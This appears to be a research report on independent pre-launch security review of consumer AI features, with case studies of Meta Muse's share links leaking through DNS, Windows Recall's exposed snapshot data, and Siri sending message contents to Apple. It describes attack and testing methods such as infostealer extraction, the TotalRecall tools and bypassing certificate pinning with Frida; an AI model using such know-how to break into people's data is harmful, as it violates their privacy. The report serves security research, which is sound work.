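# Independent security review of consumer AI features before launch: the access researchers need

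## What is an independent security review of an AI feature, and when can it happen?

An independent security review is a test of a product's defences by people who do not work for its maker and who can publish what they find. Researchers have tested operating systems, browsers and phones this way for decades, mostly after the products went on sale. These products now contain AI features that summarise private messages, search a record of what a person did last week, or log in to websites and buy things. Companies tend to make promises about security and privacy when they announce these features, but most outsiders cannot check the promises until the features are released to the public. Neither industry practice nor law has settled what access researchers would need to check them sooner, or on what terms.

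A consumer AI feature is an AI function built into a product the public uses, such as an operating system, a browser, a phone or a messaging app. The model, the trained program that produces the text or picks the next action, is one part of the feature. The other parts are storage for what the feature remembers, permissions that decide which files and accounts it can reach, servers that do some of the work, and an interface where people switch things on, share them and delete them. An attacker can target any of these parts.

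### Why testing the model does not test the feature

Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, shows the difference. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so it needs far more components than a chatbot. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* lists some of them: a model named Muse Spark, a separate virtual machine for each user (a computer simulated in software, which shares physical hardware with others), a system called Sentinel that sits between the agent and the internet, and a payment service. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Muse as "built from the ground up for privacy and security". Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reproduced the remark from Ars Technica a month later, when part of the product had gone wrong.

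The failure was in Muse's share button, which let a user turn a conversation into a web page and send the link to somebody else. Many services protect such links with a long random string that nobody could guess. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Muse's string was long enough, but Muse put it in the wrong part of the web address. A web address has a hostname, which names the machine to contact, and a path, which names the page on that machine. To open a page, a browser first sends the hostname, but not the path, to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. Muse put both the random string and a descriptive title of the conversation into the hostname, so each opened link sent them through DNS servers. Companies that run "passive DNS" services record such lookups and sell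 searches of them.

With one query, researchers at Claroc, a security firm, searched one of these commercial datasets for Muse's content domain and found more than 6,800 share hostnames. They opened a few hundred of the pages in an ordinary browser, with no account. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses and mortgage amounts. Nobody knows how many of the 6,800 links led to anything sensitive. Claroc did not ask the people concerned what they had meant to share, and it found no evidence of misuse.

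No test of Muse Spark would have found this, because the links would have leaked even if the model had refused every malicious instruction a tester gave it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, calls it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system. It draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to argue that analyzing a whole system gives better evidence for safety decisions than analyzing components alone.

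### The parts of a security claim

A useful security claim names what a feature protects, the assumed attacker, and the boundary that should hold between them, specifically enough that a test could show the claim false. *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Meta's agent safe, secure and private. A tester can do little with that description because no single result would contradict it.

Meta (2026) made the same kind of claim when it said that every user's Muse gets a separate cloud machine that other users' agents cannot reach. The protected assets are the agent and the data and credentials stored beside it, the attacker is another customer's agent, and the boundary is the virtual machine. A researcher with two accounts could try to make one agent read the other's files, and success would refute the claim.

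Claroc's finding does not contradict that claim. Users had chosen to share the exposed pages, which relied on the secrecy of their links for protection, and any stranger with a DNS subscription could find them. Meta's spokesperson described that protection only after it had failed, explaining that a shared page "can be accessed by those with the link". A company can therefore keep a precise claim and still expose its users through a part of the feature that the claim never covered. A reviewer told to check only the published claims would probably have missed the share links.

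Companies use the same vocabulary to decide which reports to act on. For Windows, Microsoft asks two questions about a reported vulnerability: does it violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature, and is it severe enough? The answers determine whether Microsoft fixes the problem in a security update or leaves it for the next version of Windows. A researcher and a company can therefore agree on every fact of a demonstration and still disagree about whether it violated a security boundary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI systems, defines a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The Muse links count as a flaw under that definition whether or not Meta had drawn a security boundary around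 them.

Some companies promise that even their own administrators cannot read what users send to their servers, so the security design has to count the company itself as an attacker. A virtual machine separates customers from each other, but it does not by itself keep out whoever runs the physical computer, so these promises depend on other protections.

An enclave is a part of a computer's memory that the hardware or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) isolates from the rest of the system, including its administrators. Data enters the enclave encrypted, and only the program inside can process it unencrypted.

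Attestation is cryptographic proof from a machine of which software it is running. Typically, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the chip protects. The user's phone then checks the signature before sending any data. The proof identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program has flaws.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of software versions. A phone or a researcher can check an attestation against it. If phones connect only to servers whose fingerprints are in the log, the company cannot run a special version for one target without leaving a public trace.

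### Who does the testing

Longpre and colleagues place reviewers along a spectrum of independence, from the company's own staff (first-party) through contracted evaluators (second-party) to independent ones (third-party). In practice, the three groups differ in who sets the scope, who pays and who may publish.

A company's own security team has access to source code, design documents and servers, but the company sets the scope of the team's work, pays its salaries and decides what, if anything, to publish. In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) credited these teams with deep access and a lot of expertise, but argued that they still cannot test everything that needs testing. Longpre estimated that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people in tens of languages, and a testing team probably lacks fluent speakers of many of them. Brundage and colleagues describe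 internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release is not delayed.

When a company hires a firm to review its feature, it pays the firm under a contract that sets the scope and usually gives the company a say over publication. Much of this work is penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as an intruder would, look for failures nobody listed in advance, and combine small weaknesses into a serious one. This work can be very good. Brundage and colleagues note that testers and companies often fix problems together, and that testers can take an adversarial view of a system without damaging the relationship. They also draw a warning from financial auditing, where the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

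Longpre also puts the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in this middle group with OpenAI's network of invited testers. The institute does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, so the argument about money does not apply to it. However, it still needs a company's agreement to get early access.

Outsiders who choose their own questions set their own scope. They, their employers or their funders pay for the work, and they can publish when they judge it right, within the law and the product's terms of use. However, they usually lack access. *FLARE-AI* and the Muse case both concern products already released to the public, and Claroc worked with a purchased dataset and a browser. In its review of earlier research, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes developers as deciding who gets access to their models and in what form, while researchers who probe those models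 risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

Writers use "third-party" in different ways, which obscures these differences. Longpre and colleagues reserve it for independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues apply it to professional auditors who see confidential material, possibly under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a tester may say. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. In this report, a review is independent if the reviewers do not work for the developer and can publish what they find. A paid audit meets the first condition and sometimes the second.

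In coordinated disclosure, an outside researcher reports a flaw privately to the company and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The practice is about three decades old in software security, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for it.

In a bug bounty, the company pays for valid reports under rules it writes. Google paid researchers $12 million in one year, according to Longpre, but its AI programme accepts reports on only three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines. Longpre and colleagues describe Anthropic's bounty for model safety as open only to people the company invites.

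### From internal build to general release

A feature usually reaches the public in five steps, though companies name them differently and often skip some. A build is one compiled version of the software. The two preview steps together make up a staged preview, in which growing groups of testers get the feature before everyone else.

| Step | Who has the feature | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
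| Internal build | Employees, and any firm the company hires this early | Source code, design and servers, while large changes are still cheap |
| Confidential build | A few outsiders under NDA, such as hardware partners, contracted testers or a government institute | Whatever the company hands over, which may be a working build without code or server access |
| Invited testers | People whom the company selects or accepts from a waiting list | The feature's behaviour on their own devices and accounts, under the preview's terms |
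| Public preview | Anyone who signs up and has suitable hardware | The same, with more people looking and usually more freedom to publish |
| General release | Every eligible customer, attackers included | The finished feature with real data, though seldom the code on the company's servers |

In this sequence, the people who can read the code in the first weeks are the least free to publish. By the time anyone may examine the feature and write about it, they must do so without inside access. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice with AI models at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while only a select few got early access. Their survey covered models at the leading developers, not features such as a share button, so it is indirect evidence for consumer products.

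Outsiders obtained Windows Recall, which records a computer's screen, between its announcement and its general release. A preview like this helps less than one might expect in working out how closely each kind of access has to match each kind of claim.

### What changes at launch

A company that learns of a flaw before launch can change the design before any user is harmed. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers addressed before release.

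The Muse flaw would have been easy to fix at that stage. Moving the random string and the title from the hostname to the path would have kept both out of DNS records. An invited tester who knew how DNS works could have seen the problem in the structure of a single link, without needing 6,800 of them, and raised it before a customer shared anything. Claroc reported the flaw to Meta's bug bounty on October 8, about a month after launch, and Meta had suspended sharing by October 20. According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), 40 tested pages no longer opened after the suspension, but their addresses were still in the DNS records. Those addresses contain the conversation titles, and the records belong to other companies, so Meta has no obvious way to remove the titles.

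Earlier review also has limits. Some flaws appear only when millions of people use a feature in ways nobody planned. Longpre therefore argues for testing after deployment as well, and regards the three kinds of reviewer as complementary. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. The value of a pre-launch test therefore depends on how closely the version tested matches the version shipped, including its hardware, settings and server software. Server software is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. According to Longpre and colleagues, users of hosted products cannot see which version they are using, and a researcher may be unable to reproduce a flaw once the company has changed something.

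Neither limit is a reason for independent reviewers to wait until launch. Longpre and colleagues observe that policy discussions of pre-deployment testing tend to focus on the developer's own staff and contracted evaluators, and that they overlook independent ones.

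## What happened when outsiders tested Windows Recall?

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, reads the text in it, and lets the user search everything that has appeared there. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024, for a new class of computers called Copilot+ PCs, and planned to release it with them on June 18. Outside researchers obtained the software before that date and showed that malware could easily copy the data Recall stored. Microsoft cancelled the June release, rebuilt the feature, and released it in April 2025. About a year later, one of the researchers reported that malware could still extract everything Recall had saved, and Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability.

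### The first tests, May and June 2024

When Microsoft announced Recall, it had offered no public preview, and no customers had yet received Copilot+ PCs, which contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for running AI models. Cherry (2024), in *Recall Recalled*, a note for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, described Recall as a tightly guarded secret during development. Cherry also inferred from testers' later findings that the feature had not gone through a security design review.

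A preview build of Windows, number 26100.712, already contained Recall's code, and a developer known as Albacore published a tool that turned it on for PCs with Arm processors. Cunningham's *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn't earned*, published by Ars Technica that June, reported that people could try the feature only on unsupported computers. Outsiders therefore had access because Microsoft had left the code in a build it released for other reasons.

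Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, got Recall running on a computer without an NPU in late May. Simon Willison (2024) linked to Beaumont's write-up on June 1, twelve days after the announcement and seventeen days before the planned release.

Beaumont reported in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall took screenshots, extracted the text, and stored it unencrypted in a database file in the user's own folder. Several days of use took up only about 90 kilobytes, so an attacker could have copied months of activity in a few seconds. Messages that the user had deleted in WhatsApp or Signal stayed in the file.

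Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, but this was disk encryption, which mainly protects the data on a stolen laptop. Once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and files and sends them to criminals. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then it had taken the Recall data.

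Beaumont also reported that another user account on the same PC could open the database. Cunningham reproduced part of this on a Windows developer machine. Cunningham used a second administrator account and only had to click through one permission prompt to open the folder with all the screenshots and text. Alexander Hagenah, of the financial infrastructure company SIX Group, published a script called TotalRecall that extracted the data and searched it. Beaumont held back some technical details to give Microsoft time to act before the release.

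These tests were weaker because they used neither the build nor the hardware that customers would get. Cunningham asked Microsoft whether the build matched the one meant for Copilot+ PCs but had no answer when the article appeared. The technology site Thurrott, in *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*, objected that Hagenah had hacked Recall out of pre-release builds and removed its protections. That objection would be serious if the shipping version had encrypted the database, but Microsoft's next announcement suggests that it had not.

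### Two changes of plan in June

On June 7, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft announced three changes to the version due on June 18. It updated the post a week later. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during set-up. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs them in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before they could see the timeline. Windows would also decrypt snapshots only when the user authenticated. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search index database, which appears to be the file Beaumont had read. If this encryption was new, the version announced in May presumably lacked it.

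In the same post, Microsoft said per-user encryption kept even administrators from viewing other users' snapshots, but Cunningham had just viewed them from another administrator's account. The statement may have been true of the revised version, but outsiders had no copy of it to check.

On June 13, five days before Recall's planned release, Microsoft postponed it. The company said Recall would go first, "in the coming weeks", to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft had called the original release a preview too, but everyone who bought a Copilot+ PC would have had Recall from the first day.

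iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* links Recall's delay to Hagenah's findings. Microsoft cited feedback without naming anyone, though it later thanked "researchers and the security community" for helping to shape Recall. Beaumont's post, Hagenah's tool and a wave of public criticism all arrived within about two weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Outside testing seems to have helped stop the release, but only because the build had leaked the feature early.

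### What Microsoft claimed in September 2024

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), dated September 27, describes a largely new design. The design keeps Recall's data in an enclave that even the computer's administrators can't access. The encryption keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the PC, and on the user's Windows Hello identity.

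To search under this design, the user opens Recall and authenticates with Windows Hello. The enclave then decrypts the relevant data, runs the search, and passes the results to a background program called the Snapshot Service. Windows runs that service as a protected process, which makes it harder for other programs to read its memory. The results then appear in the Recall interface, which runs outside the enclave and which Microsoft described as "untrusted in this architecture".

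Microsoft worded some of its claims as absolute and others as matters of degree:

| Protection | What it guards against | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is off until the user turns it on, and the user can remove it | Recording people who never chose it | Absolute: without opting in, no snapshots |
| Encryption of snapshots and the search index | Other users of the PC | Absolute: "always encrypted" |
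| The enclave | Administrators and the kernel, the core of the operating system | Absolute: an "isolation boundary" |
| Windows Hello | Anyone who has not authenticated as the user | Absolute: snapshots are available "only after" authentication |
| Authorization that expires, with limits on repeated requests | Malware that waits for the user to authenticate | Partial: "restricts attempts" |
| Protected process for the Snapshot Service | Malware that reads results after they leave the enclave | Partial: "further limiting" access |
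| Filter for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers | Storing them by accident | Partial: "helps reduce" it |

Company representatives left out some of these qualifications when they spoke to the press. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, told Windows Central that "anything sensitive is always encrypted". But according to the architecture document, Recall has to decrypt a snapshot to show it to the user.

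Microsoft also listed three reviews. Its internal Offensive Research and Security Engineering team (MORSE) had spent months on design reviews and penetration testing, which Microsoft says the team does for Windows features in general. A "third-party security vendor" had carried out what Microsoft called an independent design review and penetration test. The company had also completed a Responsible AI Impact Assessment, which covered topics including fairness, transparency, privacy and security.

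Engadget noted at the time that Microsoft had not named the vendor. Microsoft also did not link to a report, and it appears never to have published one. Outsiders therefore do not know which version the vendor tested, how long it had, which attackers it considered, or whether Microsoft fixed every problem it found. The vendor may have done excellent work, but the only public evidence is one sentence from Microsoft, which paid for the review. Some companies do publish such audits, at least in part.

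### From the first public build to general release

Microsoft released the first public build of the new Recall on November 22, 2024, more than five months after promising a release within weeks and 56 days after publishing its security claims. During those 56 days, journalists could repeat the claims and researchers could study the diagrams, but the public had no software to test.

Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) describes a first build that ran only on Copilot+ PCs with Snapdragon processors. Owners of AMD and Intel models had to wait until December 6. Microsoft invited security researchers to report problems through its existing bug bounty for Windows preview builds.

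Testing began soon afterwards, though much of it was journalism. In December, Tom's Hardware found that Recall saved credit card and Social Security numbers even with the filter on. The reviewer also opened the timeline from another computer, using a four-digit PIN and the remote access program TeamViewer. Microsoft had disclosed that a PIN would work as a fallback, so this did not contradict the September document, but it showed that an attacker with the PIN and remote access to the computer could open the timeline.

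In April 2025, as wider release approached, Beaumont wrote, after talking to many people, that it was "pretty clear there's been zero published research on Copilot Recall in almost a year". He added that news articles had just repeated Microsoft's assurances. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* quotes him and summarises his own tests of the preview. He found that security and the set-up process had improved, but Recall still captured Signal chats and card numbers, and apps could not opt out of being recorded. He also thought he might have found the decryption key.

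Beaumont's remark needs some qualification because it rests on conversations rather than a systematic search. Tom's Hardware did publish a test, although it covered the filter and not the enclave. "Almost a year" also includes more than five months with no public build, so the time available to test the new design was closer to five months. Researchers may also have examined the enclave, found nothing wrong, and not written it up.

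Even so, researchers published surprisingly little about Recall once people could download it, given its bad reputation. Hardware is probably part of the reason. The September design runs only on Copilot+ PCs, and Recall checks for the protections it needs. That check makes sense for security because the enclave depends on the hardware, but it presumably also prevented researchers from testing Recall the way Beaumont and Cunningham had, so they now had to own or buy a Copilot+ PC.

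Time matters too, though perhaps less than it seems. Beaumont needed about a week in 2024 because the database was in plain text. Finding a flaw in an enclave, or in the programs around it, takes more skill and usually longer. The preview was also still changing, and Microsoft warned testers that updates might require it to reset their saved snapshots. Still, a researcher who bought a suitable PC on the first day had 154 days before general release. That should have been enough for a determined team, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

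The bounty would pay nothing to someone who spent two months confirming that the enclave worked, or, presumably, to someone who found a problem that Microsoft regarded as part of the design. Outside research was allowed during the preview, but none was commissioned as part of it. The one outside firm known to have been paid for a security review of Recall apparently never published its results.

Microsoft began the general release in stages on April 25, 2025, again only for Copilot+ PCs (BornCity, 2025). The filter remained unreliable. TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* describes a test The Register ran that August on a Lenovo laptop. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the filter in that test skipped a bank's account and routing numbers but saved the screens that showed the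 balance and deposits. Results like these show that the filter is weak, but they don't disprove Microsoft's claim, which was only that it "helps reduce" such storage.

### Hagenah's report of March 2026

Hagenah examined Recall again after the redesign and reported a new problem to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, 315 days after general release began. The report included source code and instructions for building the demonstration tool. iTnews reports that Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on April 3, classifying the problem as not a vulnerability. Hagenah then published the tool, named TotalRecall Reloaded.

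The finding concerns the program that draws the timeline on the screen. Hagenah considers the encryption sound and called the enclave "rock solid". But the program receives snapshots and text after the enclave has decrypted them, and it lacks the protections that would keep other software in the same user account from interfering with it. Malware without administrator rights can therefore wait until the user opens Recall and authenticates, and then obtain the decrypted data. The user does not have to do anything unusual or careless at that point.

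Beaumont had reached a similar conclusion by March 11, in what CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) describes as a separate test. Beaumont wrote that a user process could simply read the database, and that no antivirus or monitoring software raised an alert. The BL:UF presents this as confirmation of Hagenah's technique. However, Beaumont's post, as CSO Online quotes it, does not explain the method used, so it is better evidence for the result than for any particular method.

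Microsoft gave its reasons in a statement to Ars Technica, which Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reproduces. Microsoft thanked Hagenah for reporting the issue responsibly and said that the access was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls" and did not bypass a security boundary or amount to unauthorized access to data. It added that authorization expires and that limits on repeated requests reduce the impact of malicious queries.

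### Was it a vulnerability?

Both sides rely on the September 2024 document. Microsoft's case is that the document placed the boundary around the enclave and explicitly left the interface outside it. Microsoft also wrote that Recall must release information when the user asks for it, and that programs outside the enclave receive data only after authorization. In Hagenah's demonstration, the user authorized the access and the enclave released the data, and nothing got into the enclave or broke the encryption.

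Thurrott makes the same case more bluntly and concludes that Recall works as Microsoft describes it. Any program a signed-in user runs, malicious or not, can reach data that the user can reach. This argument is reasonable, because malware in a user's account can usually already read the user's documents and record the screen, and most Windows programs display private information without special protection. If Microsoft had to treat each of these cases as a vulnerability, much of the software people use would count as vulnerable. Thurrott also notes that Recall is optional and does not send its data to Microsoft, and credits Hagenah for reporting the issue privately this time before publishing it.

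Beaumont had answered a version of this argument in 2024. Infostealers collect data automatically from large numbers of victims, and Recall gives them a searchable history that most PCs do not contain. By copying Recall's data, malware can get what the user saw before the infection, which it could not get by recording the screen. The original version could keep about three months of snapshots on a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, according to Cunningham. This access therefore matters even though malware can do other damage, but it may still fall outside what Microsoft calls a vulnerability.

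Microsoft's own statement about malware is a harder problem for the company. It wrote in 2024 that the expiring authorization "restricts attempts by latent malware" to "ride along" with the user's authentication and steal data. That malware is already on the PC and waits for the user to authenticate, as Hagenah's tool does. Microsoft had therefore considered such an attacker. It also runs the Snapshot Service as a protected process to shield results that have left the enclave, but the timeline program receives the same kind of data without similar protection. The document thus gives readers some reason to expect that the data would stay protected until it appeared on the screen.

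Whether the "ride along" statement is false depends on the word "restricts". The new design does restrict malware more than the first version did. In 2024 an infostealer could copy the file at any time, while in 2026 the malware had to wait for the user to open Recall. Someone who never opened it would be much better protected than before. But most readers would probably take the statement to mean that malware riding along gets only a little, such as the snapshots the user looked at during that session.

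Hagenah says the tool extracts everything Recall has ever captured. Windows Central reports that the access can last long after the user stops using Recall, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's remark that the time limit reduces the impact. Measurements could settle this factual part of the disagreement. The September document gives no figure for how long an authorization lasts or how much a program can request in that time. If Microsoft had promised, for example, that one authentication could expose no more than an hour of history, a single test would have shown whether the promise held.

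The argument about authorized access does not cover Hagenah's other findings. He reported that, without Windows Hello, a program could extract some screenshots, read some of the database's metadata, and delete all of Recall's data. If he is right, this conflicts with Microsoft's claim that snapshots are available only after authentication. These smaller findings received less attention than the main one, but they seem to challenge Microsoft's promises more clearly. iTnews describes the deletion problem as separate from the March 6 disclosure, so Microsoft's ruling may not have covered it, and the company's published statement does not address it specifically.

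Microsoft's classification of the main finding is consistent with its own rules, because Hagenah did not cross the boundary the company had defined. Hagenah is also right that the design did not work as an ordinary reader of the "ride along" sentence would have expected.

Under that classification, Microsoft's criteria did not call for a security update. Hagenah told CSO Online that stronger protections for the timeline program would be a fairly simple partial fix and would block the technique he demonstrated. A lasting fix would take more work, because Windows would have to draw the timeline inside a protected process or display it without ever handing the raw data to an unprotected one.

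A reviewer could have raised this before general release. The September 2024 document already said that the interface was outside the enclave, so a reviewer could have asked what protected it. MORSE or the unnamed vendor may well have done so. Perhaps they recommended stronger protection and Microsoft declined, or perhaps the vendor's contract excluded malware running as the user. With a published report, customers would have known which explanation was right seven months before general release. An outside researcher with the November build might also have found the weakness if that build's timeline program worked as it did in 2026, but nobody has established that it did.

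### Recall since April 2026

Microsoft does not appear to have changed its position. The BL:UF's summary of the dispute, from late September 2026, mentions no fix. It also reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, which limits both the harm from any flaw and the number of people equipped to look for one. Meanwhile, Windows Central lists Signal, the Brave browser and AdGuard among the products that now block Recall from capturing their content.

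Recall's future is less clear. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, mentions January reports that Microsoft was rethinking the feature and might continue developing it under another name. In November, *Windows 11* (2026), a notice on the German investor site FinanzNachrichten, said that Microsoft apparently planned to extend the rollout after some changes. This is thin evidence, and Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed the plan.

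Microsoft is also testing a separate app, code-named Project Pantheon, that stores only what the user chooses to save, which avoids the automatic recording that alarmed people in 2024. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* gives its current name as Context Vault. But Huculak reports that the test version can use cloud AI models and includes a connection that could let outside AI tools, such as Claude and Cursor, read the saved material. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and access controls for each app, but it has not confirmed any of them, or any link between the app and Recall. The news site Windows Latest found the app through an unlisted Microsoft Store page, so outsiders were again examining a Microsoft memory feature before the company had offered it to them.

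## What must a researcher have to test a security claim, and where do staged previews fall short?

To test a security claim, a researcher tries to produce a result that the claim rules out. The access needed depends on the claim. Beaumont needed only a copy of Recall and a way to open its unencrypted database. Checking what a company's server does with a message may require access that no customer has. The table covers six promises that companies commonly make about consumer AI features. Network capture means recording the data a device sends and receives, and debugging tools let a tester pause a running program, read its memory or change its behaviour.

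| Claim | Result that would show it false | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | An account or program without permission reads saved content | Shipping hardware, administrator rights, debugging tools, and design documents that show where the keys are |
| Isolation from other software | Code outside the boundary reads or changes something inside it | The same, plus a precise description of the boundary |
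| "Data never leaves the device" | The user's content, or something derived from it, appears in outgoing traffic | Network capture on shipping hardware, and debugging tools to read encrypted traffic |
| Deletion on the server | Deleted content turns up again in an answer, an export or a leak | Server software, backup settings and logs, though even these cannot prove deletion |
| Filtering of sensitive content | The feature saves something the company said it would catch | Repeated trials on a fixed version, and a list of what the filter covers |
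| "Off means off" | The feature still records or sends data after the user switches it off | Network capture, administrator rights to watch files, and server software if the server does the recording |

### Tests on the device

A failed attempt to read encrypted files does not show that the encryption is strong. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes an attempt to open the redesigned Recall's database and screenshot files in December 2024. The reviewer could not open any of them, and could not tell how good the encryption was. To find out, a tester has to learn where the keys are, which programs can request decrypted data, and what those programs do with it. Hagenah found Recall's weakness in the last of these.

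Isolation claims often concern attackers with administrator rights, so the tester needs those rights too. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page about AI agents that work on a Windows PC, states as a principle that administrators should have no special access to an agent acting for somebody else. A tester could not show a breach of that principle from an ordinary account. The page also helps testers locate the isolation boundary. Each agent has its own account and runs in a separate Windows session, but it can open any folder that is open to all users of the PC. Reading such a folder is therefore not a breach of isolation.

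A "data never leaves the device" claim can take more work to test. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025), a researcher at the security firm Lumia, investigated what Siri, Apple's voice assistant, sends to the company. Magid used a Mac with Apple's released software and routed its traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between a computer and the internet. Saying "Hello" to Siri produced no traffic, but asking about the weather produced two messages to Apple. One was readable and contained the Mac's coordinates and a list of installed weather apps, including one inside a Windows virtual machine.

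The other message was unreadable because of certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only a specific certificate as proof of a server's identity and rejects the one a proxy presents. Magid disabled that check inside Siri with Frida, a tool for altering programs while they run, and found that when a user asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, Siri also sent Apple the text and the recipient's phone number. This happened even after Magid had switched off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp. With Apple's server blocked, the message still went out through WhatsApp, so Siri did not need to send Apple a copy.

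Apple acknowledged the issue in March 2025 and said it would work on a fix. In July it attributed the issue to how third-party services, such as WhatsApp, used SiriKit, Apple's system for connecting apps to Siri. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app built from Apple's documentation.

Magid's conference slides list Siri's message service as running on the device, but the same table includes message data among the things the service sends to Apple. A company can therefore truthfully say that a feature processes data on the device even if the feature also sends a copy elsewhere. For the same reason, a feature that works offline may still send data when it has a connection.

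Testing a claim that "off means off" requires similar tools and an agreed meaning of "off". In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Google had invaded the privacy of 98 million people who had turned off the Web & App Activity setting. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* put the payout at about $4 a person. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*, the jury rejected Google's defence that its privacy policies still allowed it to collect anonymized data. A network capture can show data leaving a phone after the user turns a setting off, but not whether the company then removes the user's identity, because that happens on a server.

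Filters need repeated trials because small changes in wording can reverse the result. In The Register's *Tested* (2025), Recall's filter blocked a home-made web page with a credit card form, but when the reviewer removed phrases such as "Enter payment info", Recall saved the card number. It avoided a photo of a passport but captured the same photo when another window covered part of it. Eight months earlier, Recall had saved a web page made by Tom's Hardware that explicitly asked for a credit card number. Microsoft may have improved the filter in between, or the two pages may have differed in some way that mattered. Two single trials on different versions can't show which. A tester would have to run many variations of each document on one version and count the failures. A later section covers the statistics.

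### Why nobody can test deletion on a server from outside

A tester can delete a note, ask the service for it, and get an error message. A server that erased the note would return that error, but so would one that first copied the note to a disk it never uses to answer customers. The two servers would reply identically to every request, so no amount of testing through requests could tell them apart. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary digital information leaves no detectable trace, so a server cannot prove that it kept no backup.

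Encryption reduces the problem. If only the user's phone holds the key, the server stores data it cannot read. But *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) points out that nothing can stop a server from keeping the encrypted data forever, which would become readable if somebody later stole the key or broke the encryption.

Quantum physics offers a way around this in theory. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) describes a scheme in which the recipient of a quantum-encoded message can prove they have deleted it and can no longer read it, even if they later get the key. This works because quantum information can't be freely copied like ordinary data. Phones and cloud servers don't exchange messages in this form, so the scheme can't help with today's products.

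A deletion claim can be disproved publicly, for instance if a deleted note appears in a leaked database. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the company's own server code, backup schedule and logs. These records are good for finding mistakes, such as a nightly backup that the deletion routine misses, but they are much less useful against a company that hides a copy on purpose. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction for AI audits in general. In their scheme, the kinds of audit feasible in January 2026 can find errors but are less likely to detect deliberate deception, and the kinds that could detect most deception were not yet practical.

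### Is testing from outside enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers background material such as source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

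Casper and colleagues argued that a system accepts more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box auditors must guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also cannot study the parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. A developer that knows the tests can also change the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw. When the paper was written, publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on black-box access.

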